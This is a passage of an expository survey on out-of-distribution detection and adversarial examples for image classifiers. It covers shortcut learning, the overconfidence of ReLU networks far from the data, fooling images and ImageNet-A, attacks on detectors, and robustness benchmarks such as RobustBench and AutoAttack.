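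Near classes and known ones have no sharp border between them. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the problem to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains one can take from a heap before it stops being a heap. For example, an "African bush elephant" can be counted in a test as unfamiliar to a classifier trained on "African elephant". They therefore measured the amount of shift, using a model that matches images with text. They split each picture's representation into a content part and a style part, and measured how far each part lay from the nearest training picture. They then sorted a large collection into eight levels of semantic shift (content) and eight of covariate shift (style). Most of the detection methods they tested improved by nearly 40 percentage points from the lowest to the highest level of semantic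 shift, on the same pairwise measure that Fort and colleagues used.

### The correct response

Under covariate shift, the true label is still one of the model's classes, so the model should predict it, for example by labeling a cow on a beach as a cow. Under semantic shift, none of the model's classes is correct, and the model should abstain or hand the decision to a person. If an input differs from a correctly classified one only by a perturbation too small to change the true label, the model should give both the same label.

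Yang and colleagues list adversarial examples under covariate shift because a small perturbation doesn't change the true label. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) also list them there in *Out-of-Distribution Data*. On their covariate axis, adversarial examples are closest to the training data, followed by changes in style and then changes in domain.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) describes detecting out-of-distribution inputs and declining to classify them as the simplest way to deal with them. An ordinary softmax classifier cannot abstain. The closest it can come is to give every class the same probability (0.1 each for ten classes), so that a separate rule can reject the input for low confidence. Rejecting every unusual input, however, would also exclude familiar objects in unusual settings, such as a cow on a beach. Yang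 and colleagues accept this in some cases, such as medical images, where designers may want a model to refuse any input that departs from its training data.

Designers build image networks to give the same output when an object moves or the lighting changes, so a well-designed network's output should show little sign of such covariate shift. The output should also change markedly when a new class appears, and these two demands conflict. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) tested whether detection methods could accept known classes in unfamiliar styles while rejecting unknown classes, and every method had significant difficulty.

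### Cues that stop working

A network can fail on unfamiliar inputs because it relies on a cue that predicted the right answer only in training. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule a *shortcut* if it works on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from elsewhere. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers made position independent of shape, its accuracy fell to chance.

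At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: the shape of the object, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A person would choose shape, but nothing in the data favours it. An ordinary test would not reveal which rule the network had learned, because all three give the right answers on data from the same source.

Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a network can score well at identifying cows by detecting grass. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia classifier that worked on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, so it could predict pneumonia reasonably well by identifying the hospital.

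Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how a change of surroundings affects a network's error rate. They used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by animals. Each camera's background hardly changes, and no photographer decides how to frame the animal. The data came from 20 sites in the American Southwest and covered 15 kinds of animal. They trained a network on pictures taken at ten of the sites on even-numbered days. Its error was 19.06% on pictures taken at the same sites on odd-numbered days, and 41.04% on pictures from nine sites not used in training.

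The mix of species was similar at the familiar and new sites, so a change in class frequencies probably doesn't explain the gap. The background explains only part of it. When Beery and colleagues trained and tested on pictures cropped to the animal, the error rate fell to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones. It was still more than twice as high at the new sites, perhaps because lighting and camera angle differ too. On full pictures from new sites, the network was right about 59% of the time, so the statement in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a model cannot make correct predictions outside its training set is too strong for covariate shift.

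Models that do better on familiar data usually do better on shifted data as well, but Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found conditions that reverse this pattern. They trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region of the world gave a misleading clue to the label, and they mislabelled some of the training images. Among models that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on shifted data. The usual pattern returned when the labels were clean, or when training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels.

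No relevant feature can account for a wrong label, so a model that fits a wrong label has to use irrelevant features. These features may do little harm on familiar data. But if new surroundings shift many of them in the direction that lowers the correct answer's score, their small effects can add up and change the model's answer, as aligned pixel changes do in a linear model. More training data can make this problem worse, because a fixed rate of labelling mistakes then produces more wrong labels to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' experiments with a linear model and noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it on shifted data.

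Misleading cues can also produce a confident answer when no right label exists. Geirhos and colleagues mention that a network can label a lush, hilly landscape with no animals as a "herd of grazing sheep".

### Confidence that grows with distance

A network's confidence can also rise simply because an input is far away, whatever cues it has learned. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a large family of networks. These networks consist of *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so they have the kind of linear pieces that Sotoudeh and Thakur counted. There are finitely many pieces, and on any one of them the score of class $k$ is

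$$f_k(z) = v_k \cdot z + a_k$$

where the vector $v_k$ and the number $a_k$ depend on the piece.

The theorem has one condition: within any piece, no two classes may have the same vector $v_k$. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$, which moves it away from the origin in a straight line. For almost every $x$, the confidence then approaches 1:

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \max_k \frac{\exp(f_k(\alpha x))}{\sum_j \exp(f_j(\alpha x))} = 1$$

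The proof goes as follows:

1. The pieces are convex, so once the line has left a piece it cannot return to it. As there are finitely many pieces, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
2. In that last piece, the score of class $k$ is $\alpha (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$. It changes at a constant rate, $v_k \cdot x$, as $\alpha$ grows.
3. Let $m$ be the class with the highest rate. Its lead over any other class $j$ is $\alpha (v_m - v_j) \cdot x + (a_m - a_j)$. The first term grows without limit and the second stays fixed.
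4. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probability of class $m$ approaches 1.

The word "almost" excludes inputs for which two classes tie for the highest rate. These inputs have zero volume because the vectors differ. Hein and colleagues considered this condition very weak and found it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it unless the network's output was constant. If the condition fails in some piece, the theorem doesn't apply to inputs in that piece, but it still applies to the others.

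Suppose a classifier has two classes, its input is a single number $x$, and its training data lie near 1 and −1. If the first class's logit exceeds the second's by $2x$, the first class's probability is $1/(1 + e^{-2x})$. This probability is 0.88 at $x = 1$, where there are training data, and 0.998 at $x = 3$, where there are none. At $x = 10$, the second class's probability is about two in a billion.

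Softening the probabilities after training does not prevent this. Dividing every score by 10 reduces the lead to $0.2x$, so the network reaches the same confidence as before at ten times the distance. The probability at $x = 10$ drops to 0.88, but it rises to 0.998 by $x = 30$.

A *radial basis function* (RBF) network behaves in the opposite way. Each training point $x_l$ adds a bump to the score of each class, and the bump shrinks with distance:

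$$f_k(x) = \sum_l w_{kl} \, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$$

Far from every training point, all the bumps are close to zero, so the classes have nearly equal scores and probabilities. To compare the two designs, we put one training point at 1 and another at −1, set $\gamma = 1$, and choose weights so that the first class's score exceeds the second's by $2(e^{-(x-1)^2} - e^{-(x+1)^2})$.

| $x$ | Lead of $2x$ | Probability | RBF lead | Probability |
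|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 1.96 | 0.877 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.04 | 0.509 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.999999998 | almost 0 | 0.500 |

The two classifiers are about equally confident at the training point and nowhere else. Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is far enough. With $K$ classes, every probability is within $t$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training point satisfies

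$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + Kt)}\right)$$

Here $A$ is the difference between two classes' weights, summed over all training points, for the pair of classes with the largest sum. In the example $A$ is 4, so both probabilities must be within 0.01 of one half at any distance above about 2.3.

Hein and colleagues called obtaining a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) made partial progress in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* by adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The ordinary class scores are weighted sums of the network's internal features, while the extra class's score is a weighted sum of their squares, with positive weights. As the features grow, their squares grow faster, so the extra class's score eventually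 exceeds the others.

Rashid and colleagues also pointed out that the theorem does not apply to some existing networks. The confidence can approach 1 only if one score's lead over the others grows without limit. *Layer normalisation* rescales the internal values separately for each input, which keeps the scores bounded however far away the input is. Batch normalisation does not bound them, because it rescales using statistics from the training data. Vision transformers use layer normalisation, but a bounded score can still be high. One of the two models that Gupta and colleagues fooled with meaningless images was a vision transformer, ViT-B/16.

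### What bounded pixel values change

The theorem requires inputs that can be scaled up without limit. Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, and multiplying an image by a large enough factor takes it outside that range. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge.

They tested how far inputs must be scaled for the effect to appear by multiplying random noise by a growing factor until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the results had values above 1, so they were not valid pictures. After those values were reset to 1, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the inputs. With a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values become fully bright, which leaves a nearly white picture with some darker specks. The networks are thus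 confident on valid but meaningless pictures. The theorem suggested where to look for such pictures, but it doesn't prove that they exist within the valid range of pixel values.

Without any scaling, confidence varies irregularly with distance. Hein and colleagues' MNIST network had an average confidence of 0.99 on its own test digits, 0.82 on handwritten letters, 0.65 on clothing, 0.49 on grey photographs and 0.46 on smoothed noise. That is roughly the order we would hope for, although 0.46 is still far above the 0.1 of a ten-class network that gives every class equal probability. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.95 on its own test pictures, but it was more confident on noise (0.83) and house numbers (0.80) than on the related pictures of unfamiliar objects in CIFAR-100 (0.76).

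### Recent results with vision models

Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, on pictures of unfamiliar classes and textures. They rated each picture using several common scores based on the models' outputs, with a threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. On average, that threshold also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar pictures.

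One explanation for these errors is that a model trained to separate cats from dogs needs to learn only the features that distinguish those two. If an airplane happens to have features that count towards "dog", the model can confidently label it a dog, however little it looks like one. The opposite mistake can occur when a familiar photograph contains several objects. The photograph has more than one reasonable label, so the model's confidence is low, and a detector can mistake it for an unfamiliar input.

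Using a network's internal features instead of its outputs to detect out-of-distribution inputs does not always help. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Because training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, its features for the two overlapped heavily, and a detector based on those features did barely better than chance.

Larger models reduce the problem slowly. One of the largest that Li and colleagues tested was DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a vision transformer trained on internet-scale image data. They trained a linear classifier on the model's features to separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures, using correct labels that a real detector would not have. When the unfamiliar classes were similar to the familiar ones, the classifier still misranked more than 5% of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar picture. More data from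 the known classes can even make some methods worse. Bayesian methods, for example, treat a model's uncertainty about its weights as a sign that an input is unfamiliar, but that uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, whether or not unfamiliar classes exist.

Studies disagree about whether current detectors respond more to semantic shift or covariate shift. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) used hand-picked classes to remove unnecessary differences in appearance, and found that many modern methods detect covariate shift more than semantic shift. Long and colleagues found that semantic shift mattered much more and that covariate shift had little effect. The range of styles tested probably explains some of the difference. Long and colleagues' main collection consisted of photographs much like those in ImageNet, but when they used generated pictures in styles such as papercut, many detectors became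 more likely to flag a picture as its style grew more unusual.

Researchers are still working on how to recognise known classes in new places. *WildIng* (2026) evaluates a wildlife model on camera-trap pictures from the African savanna and from the deserts and woodlands of the American Southwest, a much larger change of scene than Beery and colleagues' move between sites in one region. Training a model to be unsure about unfamiliar classes can make it worse at handling such changes. Li and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with extra pictures of other classes, for which it had to give every label the same probability. The extra training improved detection of most unfamiliar classes but reduced accuracy by over 10% on pictures of known classes whose appearance had changed.

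## Distance from the data and choice by an attacker as separate properties

The usual contrast sets a slightly altered photograph against an input from an unfamiliar source. These inputs differ in two ways at once. The altered photograph lies close to the training data, and someone searched for it. The unfamiliar input lies far from the data, and it usually turns up by chance. But a search can also end far from the data, and chance can produce an error close to it, so there are four combinations:

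| | Drawn without regard to the model | Searched for because the model fails on it |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the training data | An ordinary test photograph that the model gets wrong | The lion altered until a network returned "library" |
| Far from the training data | A house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles | Static evolved until a network returned "lion" |

"Close" here means close in pixel values, and an input that is close in this sense may or may not be in distribution. *TASTE* (2026), which presents a detection method, treats adversarial examples as a worst-case distribution shift but notes that they may stay near the training data in pixel space.

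The columns differ in whether the choice of input depends on the model. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that a procedure that ignores the model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, even if an attacker designed it. The model's owner can collect samples from that distribution and train on them. Goodfellow gives the example of text CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep programs out. The website has to commit to its distortions first, and programs have been able to read them since 2013. But if the procedure uses the model's weights, retraining the model changes what the procedure produces, so there is no fixed distribution to learn.

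In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) compared the average confidence of CIFAR-10 networks on familiar and unfamiliar pictures, with and without changes chosen by an attacker. Without changes, it was 0.99 for familiar pictures and 0.53 for unfamiliar ones. After a search for changes that would produce the label "cat", it was 1.00 for both. A confidence threshold can therefore catch many unfamiliar pictures that arrive by chance, but it does not help against altered pictures of either kind.

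### Definitions based on intent

Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, where it meant ordinary pictures with small changes. He later preferred a wider definition, which he and his co-authors published on OpenAI's blog in 2017. Under this definition, an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake".

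An input can be adversarial without being a slightly altered copy of another input. Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading vision model's only tag for the picture was "material". He counts the photograph as an adversarial example because he deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model. The model's output is judged against the truth rather than human perception, since people also fall for illusions. Attempts that fail to fool the model also count, because otherwise every model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

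Gilmer and colleagues adopt this definition because they care that an adversary supplied the input, "not that the example itself is somehow special". Two identical files can therefore differ in status. A photograph of a granola bar is an ordinary input if someone uploads it to a food-recognition app out of curiosity, but it is adversarial if the sender knows that the app will call it a hot dog. The sender's intent changes how often such inputs arrive, but it does not change the model's answer or indicate how far the inputs lie from the training data.

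### How much freedom an attacker has

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five levels of freedom in what an attacker can submit:

- *Indistinguishable perturbation*: the attacker receives an input drawn from the data and may change it only in ways that no person could detect.
- *Content-preserving perturbation*: the attacker also receives a starting input, but may change it visibly as long as the content survives. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright software, and their viewers don't mind.
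- *Non-suspicious input*: the attacker may submit anything that a person would take for genuine. Someone banned from a building could wear any disguise that defeats the face-recognition cameras without alerting the guards.
- *Content-constrained input*: the attacker may submit anything that carries a certain payload. Spam still has to advertise something, and malware still has to run.
- *Unconstrained input*: the attacker may submit anything at all, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

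"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no compelling case of an attack that required an indistinguishable change. Subtlety can help an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't make a subtle change can usually make a larger one or start from a different input. Yet more than fifty papers on defences assumed an attacker who receives a random test input and may change it only slightly.

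Many of those papers used the example of someone subtly altering a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could more easily knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. Both methods work in any light and require no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

An attacker may not need to alter anything. In the *test set attack*, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Defences that raise the error rate on unaltered inputs make this easier. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially misclassified 12.7% of unaltered test pictures, compared with 4.8% after ordinary training. An attacker sending random test pictures would need about 8 attempts on average to find a mistake by the defended network, and about 21 for the undefended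 one.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested Mądry's MNIST defence, which had survived many attacks within its L-infinity budget, against changes outside that budget. When they altered only pixels away from the digit's strokes, the network classified none of the pictures correctly. Drawing a single straight line across the digit at a random angle also caused an error, after a median of six attempts. People can still read these digits, but the changes are so large that a budget wide enough to include them would also allow one digit to be turned into another. Improving the defence within its usual budget is therefore unlikely to help.

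Their survey of attacks dates from 2018, and they describe it as a cursory first step, so it doesn't prove that no attacker will ever need an invisible change. Their argument about incentives is stronger, because an attacker with several options has little reason to choose the most restrictive one. That argument doesn't make small perturbations less interesting scientifically. Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, calls the small-change setting a toy game that is useful for basic research because it is clear and hard to win.

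Goodfellow also disagrees with his co-authors' claim in the paper that a classifier that errs over a larger volume of input space should be easier to attack. He argues that volume is usually irrelevant, and that how easily someone can find an error, repeat it and use it against other models matters more. The outputs of FGSM, the one-step attack, fill no volume, but they fool most undefended models, and an attacker can compute them directly. His view better fits the concentric-spheres experiment, where errors were extremely rare but a search reliably found them.

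### Images evolved from noise

Nguyen and colleagues found their unrecognisable images through a search that did not start from a correctly classified picture. They used an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best image found so far for each class. At each step it copies one of these images at random, mutates the copy and runs the network on it. If the network gives any class a higher probability than it gave that class's current best image, the mutated image replaces that one.

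The study encoded images in two ways. In the *direct encoding*, each pixel value starts as random noise and mutates independently. In the *indirect encoding*, a small evolving network computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repeated patterns. Users of a public website had evolved recognisable objects with the indirect encoding by choosing the images they liked, so this encoding could in principle have produced real likenesses.

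On MNIST, both encodings produced images that fooled LeNet, a small digit classifier, with a median confidence of 99.99% by generation 200, though none of the images looked like digits. On ImageNet, the results for AlexNet, a larger network, depended heavily on the search method. The direct encoding reached a median confidence of 21.59% across the 1,000 classes after 20,000 generations. The indirect encoding reached 88.11% in 5,000 generations, about the same as AlexNet's confidence on real photographs. A third search, which followed the gradient from a nearly blank image, produced mostly unrecognisable images at 99.99%. Someone who tried only the direct encoding would have concluded that AlexNet was hard to fool on most classes.

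The indirectly encoded images often contained a few features typical of the class but not its overall structure. The "starfish" image has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" image has red stitching on white. The search only had to find features that set one class apart from the other 999.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to prevent these errors by adding the images to the training set under a new label, "fooling images", and retraining. On MNIST, after 15 rounds of evolving images and retraining, the new class made up a quarter of the training set, but they could still evolve new images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, however, one round with 9,000 added images cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%.

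The retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the public website into the new class, although it had not been trained on pictures like them. It had apparently learned to detect the style of the indirect encoding, which is easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits. The ImageNet result is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because detecting that style would protect the network against one image generator, but not necessarily against a different kind of search.

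These images are adversarial under the intent-based definition, but the formal definitions of adversarial error don't cover them because there is no original image to compare them with. Both facts make sense if being far from the data and being found by a search are separate properties, and these images have both.

### Photographs selected because a model fails

A search can also run through existing photographs without altering them. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used such a search in *Natural Adversarial Examples* to build a test set called ImageNet-A. They chose 200 ImageNet classes distinct enough that confusing them would be a clear mistake, and downloaded pictures of them from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. They discarded a picture if either of two versions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, got it right in any of ten crops or gave the correct class more than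 15% confidence. They also limited how often any one confusion could appear, and finally picked clear, valid pictures by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 pictures, cut these to a shortlist of 1,452 and kept 80. The full set has 7,500 pictures.

ResNet-50's failure on these pictures is therefore guaranteed, so the informative result is that other networks fail too. DenseNet-121, which played no part in the selection, had an accuracy of about 2%, compared with over 90% on ordinary pictures of the same classes. The mistakes follow recognisable patterns. One network classified a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, though there was no pumpkin in the picture, and a black and white dragonfly was classified as a skunk.

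The 2% is closer to a measure of how many mistakes networks share than of DenseNet-121's accuracy on photographs from the web, because the selection removed the pictures that a similar network could classify. Larger networks of the time shared somewhat fewer mistakes; ResNet-152, for example, scored 6.1%. Adversarial training on small perturbations raised the accuracy of another network, ResNeXt-50, only from 1.31% to 2.69%, while reducing its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 89.22% to 81.88%.

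Hendrycks and colleagues made a companion set, ImageNet-O, of 2,000 pictures from classes outside the standard 1,000. They kept only pictures that ResNet-50 assigned to one of the standard classes with high confidence. The pictures come from a larger collection gathered in the same way as ImageNet, so their colours and textures offer few clues that they are unfamiliar. Using confidence to detect them worked about as well as guessing, even with other networks.

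The name "natural adversarial examples" uses "adversarial example" in its wider sense and does not quite fit the intent-based definition. The people who selected the dragonfly photographs wanted to fool a network, but the photographers did not. "Searched for" therefore describes ImageNet-A better than "designed", and it applies equally to the work of a curator, an evolutionary algorithm or a gradient attack.

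### Unfamiliar inputs altered to look familiar

An attacker can also start with a picture from an unseen class and search for a small change that makes a detector classify it as familiar. Sehwag and colleagues call these altered pictures "out-of-distribution adversarial examples", another broad use of the term, since the starting picture has no correct label on the model's list. In their tests, detectors that caught about 85% of unmodified unfamiliar pictures missed up to 99.8% of the altered ones. Adversarial training was also a poor defence. Attacks that started from unfamiliar pictures produced the attacker's chosen label up to four times as often as attacks that started from familiar ones.

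Stronger models were also vulnerable. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) examined detectors built on a large pretrained vision transformer. The measure was again the share of pairs ranked correctly, where each pair had one familiar image, from CIFAR-100, and one unfamiliar image, from CIFAR-10. Guessing scores 50%. One detector, based on how far an image's internal features lie from the centre of each class, scored 98%. Adversarial changes to the unfamiliar images of at most 1/255 per pixel value reduced its score to 41%. A variant that subtracts the distance to the centre of all the training data fell only from 97% to 72%. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, fell from 95% to below 10%.

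Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, computed a guaranteed upper limit on a network's confidence that holds for every picture within a small distance ε of an unfamiliar one. The method tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit can take. If a unit computes $2a - b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.2 and 0.4, its output must lie between 0.4 and 1.0. Carrying these ranges through every layer gives an upper limit on how far each class's score can exceed any other's. With ten classes, if no score can exceed another by more than 0.97, no class can receive more than about 22.7% confidence.

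Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks to keep this limit low around a large collection of unfamiliar pictures. For a picture of a chimpanzee, they proved that a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence stays below 22.7% after any change of up to 0.01 to each pixel value, so no search can find an exception within that range. The classifier lost almost no accuracy on familiar pictures. However, a change of 0.01 is hardly visible, and the guarantee does not cover larger changes.

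Later work has mostly tried to resist larger changes without a proof. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) reports that some earlier robust detectors did worse than guessing under attack, and attributes much of the trouble to training on unfamiliar examples too different from the familiar ones. For example, suppose inputs are one-dimensional, with familiar inputs centred on 0 and the unfamiliar ones met in use centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the unfamiliar training examples also centre on 4, the best boundary is at 2, and the detector accepts about 2% of unfamiliar inputs. If they centre on 10, the boundary moves to 5 and the detector accepts 84%. An attacker who can shift each input by 1 raises these figures to 16% and 98%. Mirzaei and colleagues therefore generated varied training images close to the familiar classes but distinct from them, and gained up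 to 50 percentage points under attack on the pairwise measure.

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, built a network whose last part lets an image's features evolve over time towards one of two resting points, one for familiar inputs and one for unfamiliar inputs. Training makes these points stable, so the effect of a small disturbance should die away. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, this raised the detection score under attack from 37.8% to 80.1%. No other detector they compared did better than guessing when each pixel value could change by 8/255.

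An attacker can also alter a familiar picture so that the detector rejects it. Many detectors count any altered picture as out of distribution, which treats distance from the data and choice by an attacker as the same property. Li, Chang and Chen (2025) object in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* that this causes needless alarms, because an altered picture of a known class still has a correct label. Their detector has to accept familiar pictures and reject unfamiliar ones, whether or not someone has attacked them. On CIFAR-10, it ranked about 7 percentage points more pairs correctly than the previous best method, averaged over five attacks and a test without an attack.

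Most detectors in ordinary use have no such training. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) examined 16 detectors that work on existing classifiers without retraining. They judged only two even partially robust to attacks on the classifier, and attacks on the detector itself are a further problem. The standard OpenOOD tests don't include adversarial examples.

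*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) shows that detectors of this type still perform poorly under attack. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and changes of up to 8/255 to the unfamiliar images, standard scores ranked only 3% to 18% of pairs correctly. The paper's method makes 25 noisy copies of each input, takes the median score and rewards confident inputs whose scores vary little. Its best version ranked 58.8% of pairs correctly. More noise helps under attack but harms ordinary detection. In one version, raising the noise level increased the result under attack from 19% to 50% but reduced the result without an attack from 91% to 59%.

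### What each combination implies for risk

Random testing works well for failures that happen by chance. If a model makes no mistakes on 10,000 random draws, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on that source is below about 0.03%. Estimating the error rate on an unfamiliar source requires a separate sample from that source. The 41% error that Beery and colleagues measured at new camera-trap sites is a reasonable estimate for similar sites in the same region, but not for a snowfield or a zoo.

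Neither figure limits what a search can find, close to the data or far from it, and neither does a failed search, as the three searches on AlexNet showed. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests this directly with a score based on how stable a model's decision remains when the input changes slightly. The score correctly distinguished clean images from attacked ones in 80% of pairs when the attack ignored the score and changed pixel values by up to 4/255. This dropped to 9% when the attack also aimed to make the decision stable, though the attack then fooled the classifier less often.

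This is a reason to be cautious about Stoica and colleagues' method, which also relies on stability. They tried an attack aimed at their complete score, and it did less damage than their standard attack, but a stronger one might do more. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences against small perturbations that proved weaker in later tests than first reported.

Choosing a model therefore requires an estimate of how often attackers will appear. If a fraction $q$ of inputs comes from an attacker, the expected accuracy is

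$$(1 - q) \, A_{\text{ordinary}} + q \, A_{\text{attacked}}$$

where the two terms $A$ are the model's accuracies on ordinary and attacked inputs. Goodfellow applies this to an undefended ImageNet classifier and a defended one that is less accurate on ordinary pictures. The defended model is the better choice only if at least 7.1% of inputs are attacks. No test set can supply $q$, and it may depend on the choice itself, because attackers may prefer the weaker model. The accuracy under attack is also uncertain, since it comes from a particular attack and a better one could lower it.

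## How the two kinds of error are measured

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard that compares image classifiers under attack. The leaderboard lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no defence as 94.78% accurate on the unmodified test pictures, 73.46% accurate on the same pictures after damage such as noise, blur and fog, and 0% accurate after a search for the worst change of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The 73.46% is an average over kinds of damage chosen without reference to the network. The 0% means that the search found an error near every picture.

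Neither figure measures whether the network becomes less confident on pictures of things it never learned. OOD detection measures this separately, and it can fail in a different way.

| | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on a shifted test set | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers sample | Test pictures from the training distribution | Damaged test pictures, or pictures of known classes from another source | One familiar and one unfamiliar collection |
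| What they vary | Each picture, within ε, by a search that uses the model | The damage or the source, whatever the model | The threshold on a score |
| What counts as failure | Any wrong label within ε | A wrong label | Rejecting a familiar input or accepting an unfamiliar one |
| What the number means | Share of pictures with no known error nearby | Average accuracy on that source | How well the score separates those two collections |

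### Robust accuracy and attack success

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test pictures for which a model returns the correct class after every change within the budget, including no change. It equals one minus the robust error. Interpreting the figure requires knowing the distance measure and ε. For CIFAR-10, the usual budgets are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. Each budget allows changes that the other does not. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves a picture by about 1.74 in L2, more than three times the L2 budget. The L2 budget allows a single value to change by 0.5, about sixteen times the L-infinity budget.

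Croce and colleagues point out that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Exact methods don't scale to large networks, so researchers estimate robust accuracy by attacking the model. An attack that changes a correct answer shows that the model isn't robust on that image, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

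The software documentation by Croce and colleagues includes a small example with 50 CIFAR-10 pictures and an adversarially trained network. The network got 46 of them right before any attack. A first attack fooled it on 19 of the 46, and a second fooled it on 1 of the remaining 27. That left 26 pictures, so robust accuracy was at most 26/50, or 52%. The *attack success rate* counts only pictures that the network originally classified correctly, so it was 20/46, or 43%. The two figures don't add up to 100% because the four natural errors lower robust accuracy but don't count as successes. (On a sample of 50, one standard deviation is about 7 percentage points. The leaderboard's figure for the same network is 59.53%.)

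Some studies report the average or median size of the smallest change that causes an error, which avoids choosing a limit ε on the size of the change. Gilmer and colleagues used such a distance for the concentric spheres. However, a poor search finds unnecessarily large changes, so the model looks more robust than it is.

### AutoAttack

Attacks used to require a good deal of tuning, and a researcher testing their own defence had little incentive to tune well. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings:

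1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the ordinary training loss.
2. The same search with a different loss, the "difference of logits ratio".
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only needs the model's outputs.

The second loss, the ratio loss, deals with a problem that arises when a network's scores are large. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes no labels, but in the earlier example with cat, chicken and dog, it raises chicken's lead over cat from 1.2 to 120. Cat's probability drops to about 10⁻⁵², which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. If chicken is the true class, the computed gradient of the ordinary loss is then also zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. The ratio loss divides the true class's lead over its nearest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores.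 In the example this is 1.2/1.9, or 0.63, both before and after the multiplication.

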